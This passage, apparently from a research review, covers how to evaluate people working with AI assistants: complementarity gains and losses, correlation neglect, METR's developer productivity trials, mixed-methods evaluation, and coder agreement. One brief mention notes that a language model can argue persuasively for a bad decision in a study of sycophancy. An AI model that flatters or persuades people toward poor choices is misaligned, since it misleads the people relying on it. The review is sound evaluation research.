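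The main findings do not depend on a few extreme results. Without the outlying experiments, the gain over people alone fell from 0.53 to 0.45, and the loss against the better of the person or the AI alone shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. Selective publication is more likely than outliers to have exaggerated the gain. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

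### How steady accuracy can hide a loss

An average score also does not show whether people are catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to whether an AI system had behaved properly. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

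They define *opportunity* as the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong, and *risk* as the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored:

best possible = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

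People and AI therefore made different enough mistakes for a large gain to be possible. A less accurate partner can be more valuable if its mistakes are different. Adding a second model would have been less useful because Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash shared more of their mistakes. A perfect choice between those two models would have scored lower than a perfect choice between people and either model.

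One type of assistance showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. It did not show Sonnet's confidence. The table includes figures calculated from the study's results.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 |
| Items Sonnet got right by itself | 76.3% | 83.6% | +7.3 |
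| Items Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |

The overall figure barely moved because Sonnet had got nearly two-thirds of the items right, so a modest gain on those almost cancelled out a large fall on the others:

change in accuracy = (0.653 × 7.3) + (0.347 × −16.1) = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8

With the suggestions, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, but overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop. Someone who always knew whom to believe would now score about 72% instead of 78%.

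Listing alternatives did not help much. On two of the task sets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

In the other kind of assistance, Gemini split each task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong on its own fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of tasks, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

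These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall. The assistants also lacked web search on some tasks where the models had used it alone, which may have made their advice worse. However, accuracy fell where the models were wrong and rose where they were right, as one would expect if people were following the AI.

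How much people and AI can gain by working together is specific to these tasks, because Shi and colleagues chose ones that both people and models found difficult and rejected several on which models were already nearly perfect. If an AI is right 98% of the time, people can correct at most 2% of its answers.

The researchers also tried to choose automatically between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human and AI answers. Confidence did not predict who was right well enough to improve accuracy on average. Even when they chose the best method for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

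### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating an AI's advice as new evidence when it rests on facts they have already considered. Suppose Priya finds five details that suggest a claim is genuine and three that suggest fraud. She is about to pay the claim, which is genuine, but the assistant has detected only the same three suspicious details and recommends refusing. If Priya counts those three details again, she has six reasons to refuse and five to pay, so she refuses. If a weaker assistant had detected only one of them, she would have had four reasons to refuse and five to pay, and she would have paid.

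Psychologists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. It can also push people towards the right answer, so researchers have to average its effect over many cases. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to do this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had already applied the idea to numerical estimates.

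Kong and colleagues consider a choice between two answers. They express each side's evidence as a number that is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. Someone who ignores the overlap calculates:

total = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Here β is the weight the person gives the AI, and 1 means full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who allowed for it correctly would, on average, do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Someone who ignores it can do worse with a weak AI than without one if:

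λ > 1 − β/2

A person who gives the AI full weight is therefore at risk when they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. The table shows results calculated from the model's formulas for someone who is right 76.0% of the time alone, gives the AI full weight and already has 90% of the AI's evidence.

| AI alone | Person with AI | Most accurate option |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% | Person alone |
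| 65.1% | 75.1% | Person alone |
| 73.6% | 76.0% | Person alone or with AI |
| 76.0% | 76.6% | Person with AI |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | AI alone |

From the first row to the second, the AI becomes more capable but the person becomes less accurate. The stronger AI has more evidence, but nearly all of it repeats what the person already knows, so the person counts more evidence twice. As the AI improves further, it adds enough evidence the person lacks to outweigh this harm. Eventually the AI does better alone, because the person's double counting only makes their joint decisions less accurate.

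The harm in this example is at most about one percentage point. It would be larger for someone who gave the AI too much weight, and smaller for someone who gave it less. A little distrust can therefore protect people who do not notice the overlap, but they also benefit less from a strong AI.

### One dataset, two verdicts

Kong and colleagues then fitted their model to ChatBench, using 2,199 cases in which people had answered a question alone before using a chatbot. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the chatbot, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The data ruled out that people ignored overlap completely, but could not show how well they allowed for it.

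The researchers estimated that there was little overlap for people to ignore, 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b. At the weight people gave the AI, the model predicts that the AI could make them less accurate only if the overlap were above about 86%. The fitted model therefore gives no real example of a more capable AI reducing people's accuracy. The clearer problem was that people trusted the stronger AI too little. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, compared with 85.1% for people using it. With Llama, the two scores were almost equal.

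A simulation suggested that GPT-4o users would gain 2.6 points if they judged better when to trust the model. For Llama users, the simulated rule for when to trust the model did 1.4 points worse than the real people. The rule used only the person's confidence and how often Llama got each question right, while people could read Llama's reasoning and spot a bad argument.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used the same dataset but reached a different conclusion. They report that people scored 55.5% alone, GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and people using GPT-4o scored higher than both. The two studies differ mainly in their estimates of how well GPT-4o performs alone. Kong and colleagues used only part of the data and left out conversations in which the AI did not commit to an answer, which probably raised the AI's score. Whether a study finds synergy can therefore depend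 on how researchers test the AI alone.

Riedl and Weidmann also report that people improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, and suggest that conversation lets people and AI work out answers together. Another possible explanation is that the AI could solve some of these questions when people asked them differently than the test did. In another dataset, people who received fixed AI advice and could not reply did worse on every question the AI got wrong than people working alone.

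Some people were consistently better than others at working with the chatbots, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had did better when working with it, but no better when working alone. A company that chose staff for AI-assisted work by testing them without AI could therefore overlook some of its best candidates.

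### Judging decisions without an answer key

All of these results, like most measures of reliance, require checking decisions against a correct answer, which does not exist for choices such as whether to open a new branch or which of two good candidates to hire.

Helzner (2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on luck. If Priya pays a claim that has a 99% chance of being genuine and it turns out to be fraudulent, she may still have decided well.

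Another option is to ask experts what they would have done, but this is costly and the experts may disagree. Helzner could not produce a credible answer key from experts' answers for a study of insurance claims. He proposes instead checking whether someone's choices are consistent with a stated standard, in his case that people should choose the option with the best expected result, given their own beliefs and values.

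Suppose Priya can pay £200 to have a claim investigated. She thinks one claim for £10,000 has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and another for £50,000 has a 1% chance. The expected loss is the same:

£10,000 × 0.05 = £50,000 × 0.01 = £500

If money is all that matters to her and an investigation would always uncover fraud, she should investigate both. If she investigates only one, her choices are inconsistent, whichever claim turns out to be fraudulent. Researchers could compare how often people make such inconsistent choices with and without the assistant. Helzner tested his method on language models working alone, so it is still untried on people working with AI.

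Consistent decisions can still be bad. If Priya wrongly believes that everyone who reports an accident late is lying, she can consistently refuse all their claims. Researchers therefore also look at how people reached a decision. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* rates AI-generated business decisions partly on whether they meet the stated constraints and how well they are justified. It is fairly easy to check whether a decision meets a constraint such as a budget, but harder to judge its justification, because a language model can argue persuasively for a bad decision.

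### Time, learning and responsibility

Even when the correct answers are known, accuracy leaves out much of what matters. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy is only relative. If people are right 30% of the time, an AI 35% and the two together 40%, there is synergy, but the joint decisions are still usually wrong. An overall gain can also hide worse results for one group of customers.

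Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to weigh gains against the resources they require. Suppose the assistant adds two minutes to each of Priya's 100 claims because she has to read its advice. She spends 200 extra minutes to get 15 more claims right, or about 13 minutes per additional correct claim. That may be worthwhile only for large claims. In Shi and colleagues' data, some kinds of assistance made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate.

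Most experiments are too short to measure learning. Judged only on their games, the students who built better games with an AI agent would seem successful, even though they understood their own code less well. Someone could also work slowly with an AI for a week and be better at the job afterwards, which a study of only that week's work would miss. To measure learning, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after a period of using it.

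Responsibility is harder to measure. The insurance company may keep Priya in charge, even though the assistant is more accurate, because customers can ask her to explain a refusal and reverse it if she was wrong. She can do that only if she has examined the claim herself. Ferrario and colleagues warn that people and AI can achieve synergy while accountability weakens. Evaluators could test for this by asking Priya to defend some of her decisions without looking at the assistant's explanation.

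## What if users' reports, behaviour and results disagree?

Priya's employer could evaluate its assistant by interviewing the claims handlers, recording how they use it and auditing their decisions. The handlers might say they are confident in their work, and the records might show them checking most of the assistant's recommendations. The audit might still find that they miss most of its mistakes. The company would then have to work out what each finding is evidence of.

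### Three ways to combine evidence

A *mixed-methods* study combines qualitative data with measurements. *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* describes three basic designs, which differ mainly in the order in which researchers collect the two kinds of data.

| Design | What the insurance company would do | What this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews first (*exploratory sequential*) | Hear from handlers that they skip the medical reports, then test how many errors they miss there | Which tasks and measures are worth testing, and then how large the problem is |
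| Interviews afterwards (*explanatory sequential*) | Find that handlers miss errors in medical reports, then ask some of them why | Which explanations are plausible, though choosing between them may take another test |
| Both at once (*convergent*) | Test and interview handlers in the same weeks, then compare the findings | Whether the two kinds of evidence agree, and on which points they don't |

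In the sequential study *Implementing traumatic brain injury screening in behavioral health treatment settings*, researchers used the numbers from the first stage to choose whom to interview and what to ask. They then compared the findings from both stages, looking for *confirmation* (both lead to the same conclusion), *expansion* (the interviews add something to a shared conclusion) and *discordance* (they conflict). *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* explains that researchers often make this comparison in a *joint display*, a table that puts related findings side by side with an interpretation of what they mean together.

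Disagreement between findings is the hardest outcome to deal with. In *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) faced it in a trial testing whether advice on welfare benefits improved the health and social lives of people over 60. They measured outcomes for 126 people and interviewed 25 of them, and the two sets of findings seemed to conflict. They outlined six ways to investigate such a conflict, including checking how rigorous each part of the study was and considering whether the methods are fundamentally different.

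A later trial of a service for people with severe breathlessness, *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, used the same six strategies because its interviews were more positive than its measurements. The researchers concluded that they had used the two methods to study different, though related, questions, so neither could confirm the other. That may well be right, but supporters of any disappointing treatment could say the same. The explanation is more convincing when researchers can name the two questions and show which evidence answers each.

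### Twelve interviews and an experiment

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held before and after an experiment on how people check a coding agent's work. In the first interviews, 12 regular users of generative AI described times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others noticed only when something went wrong. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

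The researchers used the interviews to design the experiment. They chose programming because interviewees most readily described careless checking in that area, and because code can be tested objectively. They included hidden and obvious defects because interviewees had said they judged an agent's work by whether it seemed to run. They gave each participant several tasks in a row to see how long the effect of noticing a failure lasted. They used many measures because interviewees mentioned signs of inattention ranging from short prompts to slouching.

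In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short coding tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a hidden defect in two others. In the remaining two, the defect was obvious because the code failed automatic checks. Participants had to pass these checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done.

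Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident on average than those who didn't, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round of tasks and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second.

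### Where the checking broke down

These figures show that confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right, but not what participants did wrong. To find out, Dissanayake and colleagues labelled 216 messages participants sent to the agent, along with the code they typed to test its work. They combined these labels with automatic records of what participants opened, ran and edited, and followed each task through the stages of checking.

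| Stage | Tasks that got this far | Why some got no further |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code contains a hidden defect | 71 | In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone |
| The participant makes an extra check | 65 | In 23, the check was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied |
| The check concerns a risk specific to the task | 40 | In 5, it was a sensible check for a different problem |
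| The check produces evidence of the defect | 35 | In 5, the participant did not see what the evidence meant |
| The participant recognises the defect | 30 | In 4, the participant did not manage to fix it |
| The participant fixes the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects another way, bringing the total to 28. They fixed at least one of the two by reading and editing the code directly. Both tasks are among the 65 with an extra check, but not among the 40.

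One task shows how an extra check could be useless. The agent had to add up each member's charges at a club and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, telling the agent to "check" its work, or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return 50.

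People made extra checks in 92% of the tasks, but more than half of the failures (23 of 43) came from people who checked without looking for anything in particular. A reminder to check the code would therefore have done little to help them. An evaluator who only counted extra checks might have concluded that people were supervising the agent well.

Interviews after the experiment suggest why some participants checked their solutions weakly. One had run the tests and the compulsory checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", despite a warning in the instructions. Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if it mattered. A third noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, as required, and wrote a test that failed. The code and messages show what each participant did, but not that the second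 had decided the task was not worth more effort.

Measurements of the body added little. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably differ between tasks with and without defects, or between defects that people fixed and ones they missed. Across all participants, people's eyes stopped less often in tasks where they fixed the defect (147 stops per minute) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed. The overall pattern may therefore have reflected differences between people who tended to find defects and people who didn't, rather than how people's eyes move when they check well.

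Time was a better sign of whether participants had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed it (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time must have been a result of success, because participants who found a defect then had to repair it.

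Changes in a person's self-ratings were still informative, although one person's rating could not be usefully compared with another's. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they had fixed the defect than on the one where they had missed it. However, they gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

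Several participants said that seeing a failure had made them more careful, but the results only partly support this. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, though, and overall people were no better at fixing hidden defects after an obvious failure (40%) than before one (39%). The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while the share of tasks with an extra check stayed at about 91%, so their checks seem to have become better targeted. Everyone saw their results between the rounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of practice.

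The 39% applies to this study and is not a general estimate of how often programmers catch an agent's mistakes. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the hardest defect to 9 in 12 for the easiest. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but both groups were small. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had planted the defects.

### When developers felt faster but were slower

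METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, found an even sharper conflict between what people believed and what happened. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. The outcome was the relative change in time:

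S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they put the reduction at 20%. But after adjusting for task difficulty, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers misjudged how much time AI saved them, although they were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their predictions of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without), and their reports of the time they spent on each task were usable enough to supply the study's main outcome. Time saved is much harder to judge because nobody does the same task both ways, so developers have to imagine how long it would have taken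 the other way.

To find out where the time had gone, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They analysed 74 recordings that passed their quality checks. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. The share of time with no visible activity on the screen also rose somewhat.

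The researchers also interviewed and surveyed all the developers, and grouped passages from their notes into themes. With this and the recordings, they considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They already knew the projects very well.
- The projects were large and complicated.
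- The AI's code was often unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The recordings helped to rule out other reasons. For example, the researchers found only three cases of unauthorised AI use in 54 recordings. The evidence was mixed, unclear or absent for ten possible reasons, including that developers had traded speed for ease. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. If so, their good impression of it may have been right about effort, though not about time.

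Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each for firm comparisons. They also warn against assuming the slowdown extends to beginners, new projects or later AI systems.

### How METR's estimate changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks.

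| Developers | When | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates point to a time saving, although both intervals include no change. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers told METR that they refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI was likely to help most.

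METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. Some were less likely to finish tasks when AI was not allowed, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the concern about missing tasks. It estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

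Asking people directly avoids some of these selection problems, but it relies on the same kind of estimate that developers had got so wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The typical answers to three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and that work did not support either person's claim.

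Some of the gap between surveys and experiments may exist because they measure different things. METR (2026) illustrates this in a separate note with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and makes four code changes, which take an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and makes eight code changes. How much faster is the engineer? It depends on which day's work one uses for the comparison:

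speed-up on the old tasks = (4 + 4) / (4 + 2) = 1.33

speed-up on the new tasks = (4 + 8) / (4 + 4) = 1.50

Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the speedups on the old and new tasks, because the extra code changes were not worth making until AI made them faster to make. The gap between the two speedups grows as AI improves. In a second example, AI makes code changes five times as fast. The engineer is then 1.67 times as fast on the old tasks and three times as fast on the new ones, but produces 2.24 times the value. A worker who claims to be three times as fast could therefore be right even if an experiment using the old tasks correctly finds a much smaller gain.

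METR has since tried a design in which participants neither choose their own tasks nor have to work without AI. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can show how much one model improves on another, but not how much either improves on working without AI, and one task cannot represent a developer's whole job.

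Faster work on individual tasks may also fail to produce more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed work records from 718 firms. It found that AI assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A developer could truthfully report writing code faster while colleagues spent longer checking it.

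### Longer sessions that looked like success

In METR's studies, objective measurements corrected people's impressions, but the reverse can also happen. Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes a team that tried to lengthen people's sessions with a conversational AI product, assuming that people stay longer with a product they find engaging. Sessions grew longer, and the figures looked good.

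Researchers interviewed and observed users and found that long sessions were associated with confusion. People were rephrasing the same question and did not know how to finish. The team began measuring success by whether people completed their tasks instead, and repeat queries fell by nearly a third within two sprints (short, fixed periods of development work).

The logs reliably recorded session length, but length was not a valid measure of satisfaction. The account comes from the company, though, and omits how many users the researchers spoke to and whether more people completed their tasks. Repeat queries would also fall if confused users gave up sooner.

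### Which evidence has authority over which claim

These cases suggest that when evidence conflicts, evaluators should split a broad conclusion such as "the assistant works" into specific claims and give the most weight to the most direct evidence for each one.

| Claim | Evidence with the most authority | Evidence that should not overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| What users wanted, felt or found difficult | Their own accounts, preferably given soon afterwards | Session length, heart rate |
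| What users did | Logs, recordings and observation | Their later memories of it |
| Whether the work was right | A check of the work against its requirements | Users' confidence, or how many checks they made |
| Whether AI caused an improvement | A comparison in which chance decides who or what gets AI | Users' estimates of how they would have done without it |
| Why something happened | Interviews and close reading to suggest reasons, then a new test to choose between them | A score on its own |
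| Whether a measurement means what researchers think it means | Interviews and observation of the people measured, as well as statistical checks | A large sample or a narrow margin of error |

As the last row indicates, a few interviews can undermine a large set of numbers. Microsoft's researchers could do this by showing that a metric meant something else, and METR's developers by revealing which tasks were missing. Such interviews cannot supply a better number, though. The developers' accounts are good evidence that METR's second estimate was too low, but poor evidence of the size of the error.

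The rule would also help Priya's employer. It should believe the handlers if they say that the assistant makes their work less tiring, and believe the records about how often they check it. Neither would be a reason to doubt the audit's finding that handlers miss most of the assistant's mistakes. The company should then read some of the failed checks, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, to see whether handlers are looking in the wrong places or failing to recognise the mistakes they see. Before the results arrive, it should also decide which evidence will answer which question, because afterwards it will be tempted to favour the finding it likes best.

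Sometimes the evidence that should count most does not exist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could not compare the company with an identical one that had no AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the researchers spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

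The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outside readers therefore cannot judge how well the different kinds of evidence support the conclusion.

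## How valid and reliable are user studies of AI?

Dissanayake and colleagues labelled the messages and tests that people typed, then used those labels to count how many people made poorly targeted checks. Another team might have labelled some of the "generic" checks as specific, which would have changed the counts. Researchers usually have two people label the same material separately to find out how much the labels depend on who applies them.

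### Agreement between coders

Suppose two researchers, or *coders*, read 100 excerpts from interviews with the insurance company's claims handlers. Each marks the excerpts in which a handler mentions checking the assistant's work.

| | Second coder marks it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First coder does not | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

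They agree on 85 excerpts, but both marked most of the excerpts, so they would often have agreed by luck. If each had marked excerpts at random, at the same rates of 80% and 85%, they would have agreed 71% of the time:

chance agreement = (0.80 × 0.85) + (0.20 × 0.15) = 0.71

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

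A kappa of 0 means that coders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains. These coders achieved a little under half of that maximum.

Kappa also depends on how common a label is. If both coders had marked 42 excerpts, neither had marked 43 and they had disagreed on the same 15, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.70. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), a model agreed with human coders on 93% of decisions about one label, yet kappa was 0.20 because the categories were so uneven in frequency. Readers could draw opposite conclusions from those two figures, so the paper recommends reporting several measures.

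The standard formula also assumes that each excerpt belongs to exactly one category, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* points out, but many remarks don't. For example, Ben's comment about confident wording and wrong dates needed two labels.

Even a kappa of 1 is evidence only of reliability. If both coders mistook Chloe's habit of reading every file for a sign of distrust, they would agree perfectly, but their coding would not be valid.

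### Why some researchers reject agreement scores

Braun and Clarke argue in *One size fits all?* that scores for agreement between coders make no sense for some kinds of thematic analysis. They distinguish three families. In *coding reliability* approaches, several coders apply a fixed list of labels and measure how often they agree. *Codebook* approaches also use a structured list, but researchers do not usually judge quality by agreement. In *reflexive* thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, the labels change as the researcher's understanding grows, and one researcher can do the whole analysis.

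Reflexive researchers use their own experience to help interpret what people say. A second researcher with a different background may notice something else without either being wrong. Braun and Clarke therefore call checks on coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" in such work. The two raters who disagreed about a chatbot's failure to respond, one reading it as a technical fault and the other as hostility, would lower a kappa score. But patients might well react in both ways, and a designer would want to know that.

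This is a good argument about interpretations, but it does not cover counts. If a company reads that 23 of 43 failures followed a generic check, it needs to know that another coder would have found roughly the same number. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* similarly asks researchers to choose checks that suit their method and to test agreement where appropriate.

Researchers who do not measure agreement still need to show that their findings are sound. The best-known criteria for this come from Lincoln and Guba. Korstjens and Moser (2017) summarise their definitions for beginners in *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research*. The examples apply the criteria to the insurance company.

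| Criterion | What it requires | What the insurance company's researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | The findings are plausible and interpret participants' views correctly | Ask handlers what the analysis gets wrong, and compare interviews with observation |
| Transferability | Readers can judge whether the findings apply elsewhere | Describe the staff, files, workload and assistant in detail |
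| Dependability | The analysis is consistent and the data support it | Record every change to the labels and the reason for it |
| Confirmability | The findings come from the data and not from the researcher's preferences | Have an outsider trace each theme back to what handlers said |

Korstjens and Moser describe a study of people learning to manage diabetes that did most of this. Two researchers analysed the first six interviews separately, then discussed their differences. Participants could correct the transcripts and the interpretation, and an outside expert audited the records.

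None of these steps produces a score, so readers have to judge how well a study has met the criteria. Asking participants to check the findings also has a particular weakness in research on AI, because handlers who are unaware that they miss errors may reject a correct finding that they do so.

### Language models as coders

Labelling hundreds of interviews can take people weeks, so many researchers now give some of the work to language models. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic accounts of what refugees in a camp needed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the accounts from the researchers' outlines, because real refugees had not agreed to let anyone use their interviews to test AI.

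Two experienced people sorted each account into one of nine categories by its main need, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. This is a different measure from Cronbach's alpha, which is used for questionnaires. By convention, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 or higher counts as reliable.

The two people had an agreement score of 0.938. Against the settled human answers, 32 of the 46 model configurations scored at least 0.80. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, and the worst scored 0.169. Letting a model reason before answering could raise its score substantially, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 0.606 to 0.815. When the better models disagreed with the people, they had usually picked another need that the speaker had also stressed.

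The averages hid some weaknesses that could matter a great deal to an aid agency. Models varied in how well they recognised needs expressed indirectly and how well they recognised discrimination. Someone who is refused medical treatment because of their identity, for example, needs different help from someone whose camp has no doctor. Real interviews may also be messier than synthetic ones. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, has developed its own AI coding feature and so has an interest in the result.

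Applying someone else's labels is also easier for a model than creating them. Marston and colleagues cite work by Jennings and colleagues in which GPT-4o agreed with people 96% of the time when it used a human-written codebook. When GPT-4 devised its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones and another 26% were reasonable alternatives, though both models are now old.

### Is agreement with people the right standard?

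All these scores treat the human answer as correct. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested that assumption. Three trained people and five language models labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, choosing from 72 labels and using about two per message. The researchers measured overlap between two sets of labels, A and B, with the *Jaccard index*:

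J = labels in both A and B / labels in either A or B

If one coder chooses "grading" and "reading" and another chooses "reading" and "lesson planning", they share one label out of three, so J is 0.33. The index ignores labels that neither coder used. Otherwise any two coders would seem to agree almost perfectly, because about 70 of the 72 labels do not apply to a typical message.

The average overlap was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Although the lower overlap would normally suggest that the models did worse, an education expert who compared pairs of label sets without knowing their source showed no clear preference for the people's labels. The person won 51.5% of the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%,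 so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between people and models.

The expert's preferences also depended on the label. The table shows how often the expert approved of a label that only one side had applied. Some of these figures are based on fewer than 20 cases.

| Label | Applied only by a person | Applied only by a model |
|---|---|---|
| English language skills | 30% | 61% |
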